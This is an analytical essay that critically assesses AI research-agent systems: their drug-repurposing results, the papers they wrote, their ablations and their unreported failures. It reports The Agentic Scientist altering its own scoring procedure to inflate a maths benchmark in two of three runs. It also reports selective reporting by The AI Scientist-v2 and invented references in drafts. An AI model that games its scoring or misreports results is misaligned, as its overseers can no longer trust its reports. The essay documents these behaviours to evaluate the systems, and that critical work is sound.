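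Binimetinib, the strongest of the first five drugs, had already shown limited benefit on its own in a trial with leukaemia patients whose cancer had returned or resisted treatment. Co-Scientist suggested using it in patients who had not yet been treated, which is a different proposal but builds on a known link between the drug and leukaemia.

KIRA6, the one success in the second test, is more original. Gottweis and colleagues measured the concentration needed for half of the drug's maximum effect, so a lower number means a more potent drug:

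| Cells | Concentration of KIRA6 |
|---|---|
| KG-1a (leukaemia) | 10 nM |
| NOMO-1 (leukaemia) | 144 nM |
| TK6 (control, not leukaemia) | 180 nM |
| HL-60 (leukaemia) | 870 nM |
| MOLM-13 (leukaemia) | 1,750 nM |

Gottweis and colleagues emphasise the 18-fold gap in KIRA6's potency between KG-1a leukaemia cells and the control cells. But the drug was about as potent against the control cells as against NOMO-1 leukaemia cells, and five to ten times less potent against the other two kinds of leukaemia cell. A dose high enough to affect those two would affect the control cells more. At best, KIRA6 is a lead for one subtype of the disease, which is also how Gottweis and colleagues interpret the pattern. They describe all of the cell experiments as an early check that cannot replace preclinical and clinical testing.

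The liver result is somewhat easier to build on, because one of the two successful drugs, vorinostat, already has US approval to treat a cancer. *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, which reports the result, also credits Co-Scientist with guiding the steps used to test its hypothesis, and says that scientists must review such hypotheses carefully.

Co-Scientist's best-known success was reproducing a finding that microbiologists had confirmed but not yet published. They had discovered how certain pieces of DNA that carry antibiotic-resistance genes spread between species of bacteria. They gave Co-Scientist a little background and asked how the same pieces of DNA come to exist in different species. Within two days, its top-ranked hypothesis matched their finding that these pieces of DNA use the tails of various viruses to get into new hosts.

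This is an impressive test, because the system could not have copied an unpublished paper. But the laboratory already had the result, which is easy to mistake for a prediction that a laboratory later confirmed. The microbiologists also supplied a well-chosen question that they knew had an answer, and finding such a question is often a large part of the work.

Robin took on more of the research process around the experiments. According to *Put the Lab in the Loop*, people only had to name the diseases and run the laboratory experiments that Robin proposed. Its main candidate for treating dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of sight loss, was ripasudil, an existing eye drug. Experiments on isolated human cells supported the idea. Robin also analysed the data, and Clinical Laboratory International reports that human analysts who worked from the same raw data confirmed its conclusions.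 That is good evidence for the analysis but doesn't show that the drug helps patients. Nature Asia notes that Robin's proposed treatments would still need preclinical tests and clinical trials.

PeroMAS has the simplest physical result. Perovskites are crystals used in a newer kind of solar cell, and most of the efficient ones contain lead, which is toxic. Human specialists made a cell from the system's top-ranked low-lead recipe, which has about half the usual amount of lead. The cell turned 17% of the light's energy into electricity, within the predicted range of 16% to 19%. This shows that the recipe can be made and works, but it is weak evidence that the system's predictions are accurate, because only one recipe was involved and the predicted range was three percentage points wide.

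### What the agents wrote up as papers

The one externally reviewed paper from The Agentic Scientist is about error diffusion, an old way of training neural networks without backpropagation. Backpropagation is the standard method, and it passes error signals backwards through the network. The researchers chose the topic, the starting program, the benchmarks and the first rubrics. One rubric ruled out any hidden use of backpropagation, which would have been an easy way to get high scores.

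Within these limits, the agents extended error diffusion from two categories to many. The resulting networks correctly identified 96.7% of handwritten digits and 61.7% of small photographs in two common tests. The researchers then prepared control tasks, such as moving simulated robots, and the agents adapted the method to them.

ALIFE 2026, a conference on artificial life, accepted the paper as a talk. One reviewer recommended a strong accept, one a weak accept and one a weak reject. Before submitting it, the researchers added 664 words to the system's draft (17.5% of its length) and deleted 405 (10.7%). They made larger revisions after the reviews.

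Some of the edits changed the findings. The draft stated that the new method "significantly exceeds" the standard one on the control tasks, and the researchers changed this to "performs on par". They also removed citations that did not support the text and added the original work on error diffusion. Lange and colleagues present the paper as the work of human researchers who used the system as a tool, which seems accurate.

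The system also produced two notable results on other problems without this steering. One improved a method that turns documents into small add-ons for a language model, so that the model can answer questions without rereading them. The add-ons interfered with one another when the model had to remember several facts. The agents found that weighting the add-ons according to the question raised accuracy from at most 51.7% to 90.8%, and two smaller changes raised it to 98.0%. Researchers had supplied the original paper, its code and the scoring program, and the test used artificial documents with numbers hidden in them. Of three combinations of model and software, two came close to a perfect score and one never reached 50%.

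The other result was an optimiser, a program that searches for good solutions by repeated trial. The researchers then tested it on seven control tasks that had played no part in its design, and it matched or beat a well-established optimiser on five. This result is the more convincing of the two because the final test used new tasks.

The psychology system wrote three complete manuscripts, on visual memory, mental rotation (turning an object around in the mind) and the vividness of mental images. Each took about 17 hours of computing and cost about $114. People had built the online tasks in advance, obtained ethical approval and checked the recruitment settings. They also launched the experiment by hand as a precaution, although Wehr and colleagues say the software could have done it. Two people monitored messages from participants while the experiment ran.

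Only the first of the three studies collected data, and the other two reanalysed them. This matters most for the third study, which found only negligible links between the precision of people's visual memory and their spatial reasoning. The system had calculated that this study needed 566 participants, but no more than 277 had usable data. If the calculation aimed for the customary 80% chance of detecting a real effect, 277 people would give only about a 50% chance, so the study might have missed the effect it was looking for.

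Experts who reviewed the manuscripts praised the writing, the data screening and the choice of statistical models. They also found errors that a casual reader would miss:

- The first study left out a significant relationship, visible in its own results, between memory errors and the vividness of people's mental images.
- The second treated two perfectly correlated quantities as if they were independent.
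- The third gave a threshold of 70% in one place and 65% in another, and stretched a theory of memory to cover tasks it was not about.

Wehr and colleagues reply that papers written by people often contain such mistakes too. They also have a good answer to the worry that an AI system will keep analysing data until it finds what it expected. The system had to record its hypotheses before it saw any data, and the data often contradicted them. In the first study, only two of five hypotheses received even partial support, and the manuscript reported this.

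### What the extra agents added

In its abstract, *The Agentic Scientist* concludes from its ablations that reliable autonomy depends on orchestration as well as on the underlying model. The measured benefit is mostly speed. In these tests, the agents had to improve a program that trains a small language model to solve maths problems. Two workers roughly matched one worker's best score in less than half the time, but adding workers did not reliably improve the final result. Workers that could read one another's notes also progressed faster than those that could not, but the two groups' best final scores did not differ significantly. Each set-up had only three runs, so the tests could have missed a moderate difference.

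A larger comparison covered 70 complete projects on five research tasks. The choice of model affected the quality of the papers, as scored by an AI reviewer, more than the choice of coding software around it. All of these comparisons used the same overall workflow, so they do not show how well a single coding agent would do with the same budget and no controller.

Co-Scientist's developers did compare it with single models. Seven biomedical experts contributed research goals, and they ranked the answers of four systems on 11 of them, with 1 as the best rank. Co-Scientist had the best average, 2.36. But if the experts had ranked the systems at random, each would have averaged about 2.5, with a standard error of

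√(1.25 / 11) ≈ 0.34.

Co-Scientist's lead over chance is less than half of one standard error. It did better in its own tournament, where its ratings rose the longer it ran, but a language model judged that tournament. Newer reasoning models were also competitive there and used much less computation. Gottweis and colleagues say that evaluations this small can't support reliable conclusions. They expect the system to improve as they replace Gemini 2.0, the model used in the study, with newer models, but these would presumably improve the single-model baseline too.

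The psychology study offers clearer evidence for one component, its system for finding and storing literature. Manuscripts contained an average of six invented references without this component and none with it. The evidence for the reviewing agents is weaker. Wehr and colleagues removed these agents from one stage at a time, for 12 runs in all. Three of those runs failed completely, while five reruns with all the reviewers in place reached consistent conclusions. But even if the reviewers made no difference, three failures spread randomly over the 17 runs would all fall among those 12 about a third of the time.

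In *PeroMAS*, the full team of agents scored 10.2% higher than a single agent with the same tools. Tools therefore don't explain the difference, but *PeroMAS* does not report whether the team and the single agent used the same amount of computation. People, rather than a meta-agent, designed the team.

### Protocols that look complete

Ross King is a pioneer of automated science. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* cites his work on the Robot Scientist, a machine that identified functional genes in yeast. King criticises current systems for writing protocols that look complete but are often unreliable.

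Several of the developers' own findings support him. The Agentic Scientist can turn a short description into a working set-up for a simple geometry problem, but it may fail on larger tasks, so people prepared the five used in the main comparison. Wehr and colleagues found that a mistake in the original question or method tended to survive several rounds of checking because later agents built on it. They suggest that people step in at the beginning, when one correction has the most effect.

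In *PeroMAS*, a language model also scored the agents' work on individual tasks higher than human experts did, by an average of 0.6 points on a ten-point scale. The gap was widest for predictions of how a material would perform, where the model gave an average of 8.3 and the experts 6.9. On complete projects, their average scores were only about 0.15 points apart, which the paper emphasises as close agreement, but similar averages do not show that they agreed about any particular recipe.

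Explicit rubrics catch some of these faults, but only those that somebody thought to list. In two of three runs with one model, The Agentic Scientist raised its maths score partly by changing how the score was calculated. The original procedure allowed one attempt at each problem, and the altered version took a majority vote over several. Neither the rubric nor the scoring program caught the change, and the researchers found it only when they read the code. The system also checks the rubric separately from choosing the new best version, so a program can be chosen for its score without meeting every condition in the rubric.

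Kosmos, which Edison Scientific released in 2025, is related to Robin but more autonomous. It spends hours at a time alternating between analysing data and reading papers. Independent scientists judged 79.4% of the statements in its reports accurate. At that rate, a report with 30 statements would contain about six errors, none of them marked. In one analysis, Kosmos overlooked a decisive column in the data until a scientist pointed it out. A reader unfamiliar with the dataset would probably have accepted the report.

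King's criticism does not apply to every protocol. The solar-cell recipe worked when people followed it, and the psychology experiment produced usable data. Still, the developers do not dispute the general point. *PeroMAS* warns that the system's suggestions may be incomplete or unsafe and that qualified researchers should review them before any laboratory work.

### The failures that nobody counts

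Published successes give no success rate without the attempts behind them. Sakana's previous system, The AI Scientist-v2, is known for writing a paper that passed peer review. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) gives the context: the developers submitted three manuscripts to a workshop, one scored above the acceptance threshold, and they withdrew it. If each manuscript had only a 20% chance, at least one of three would pass

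1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49%

of the time. The same source lists another system, Zochi, whose developers reported a paper accepted at a leading language-research conference. People had helped with the manuscript, the internal review and the replies to referees.

Peer review is also unlikely to catch the selective reporting that Luo and colleagues found in The AI Scientist-v2, because referees usually see only the finished paper.

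Lange and colleagues submitted only one paper from their new system, and it was accepted, so the result was not picked from many submissions. But people guided that project throughout, and only an AI reviewer assessed the manuscripts from the 70 projects in the main comparison. Its scores tended to rise with the numerical results (r = 0.44), but Lange and colleagues say the scores do not prove scientific correctness.

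Unpublished failures also affect what these systems propose. Co-Scientist relies on open-access literature, which contains few negative results, so it may recommend an idea that several laboratories have already tried and abandoned without publishing. The papers on Co-Scientist and Robin both call for better access to negative findings. Wehr and colleagues argue that automated systems could help supply them, because a system that publishes every study it runs would report many null results that people tend to leave unpublished.

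The Co-Scientist and Robin teams built their systems to work with scientists and say that a scientist should always be in the loop, which is a fair reply to complaints about human involvement. Lange and colleagues envision autonomous runs screening many ideas cheaply and people turning the best ones into verified results. Judged as tools for scientists, the systems have achieved something real. But they may not work without expert guidance, and these studies rarely measure how much difference that guidance makes.

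We can learn even less from these results about self-designed workflows. A useful test would compare a meta-agent with an expert-designed workflow on the same scientific problems, using the same models, tools and budget. Mimosa comes closest, but its tests compared self-designed workflows with a single agent, not with an expert's design.

Such comparisons are rare partly because they are expensive. If expert workflows succeeded in 40% of studies and self-designed ones in 50%, a comparison would need about 385 studies of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The psychology experiment cost about $4,600, including payments to participants, so 770 like it would cost roughly $3.5 million. Rerunning only the computing on existing data, at $114 a time, would cost about $88,000.
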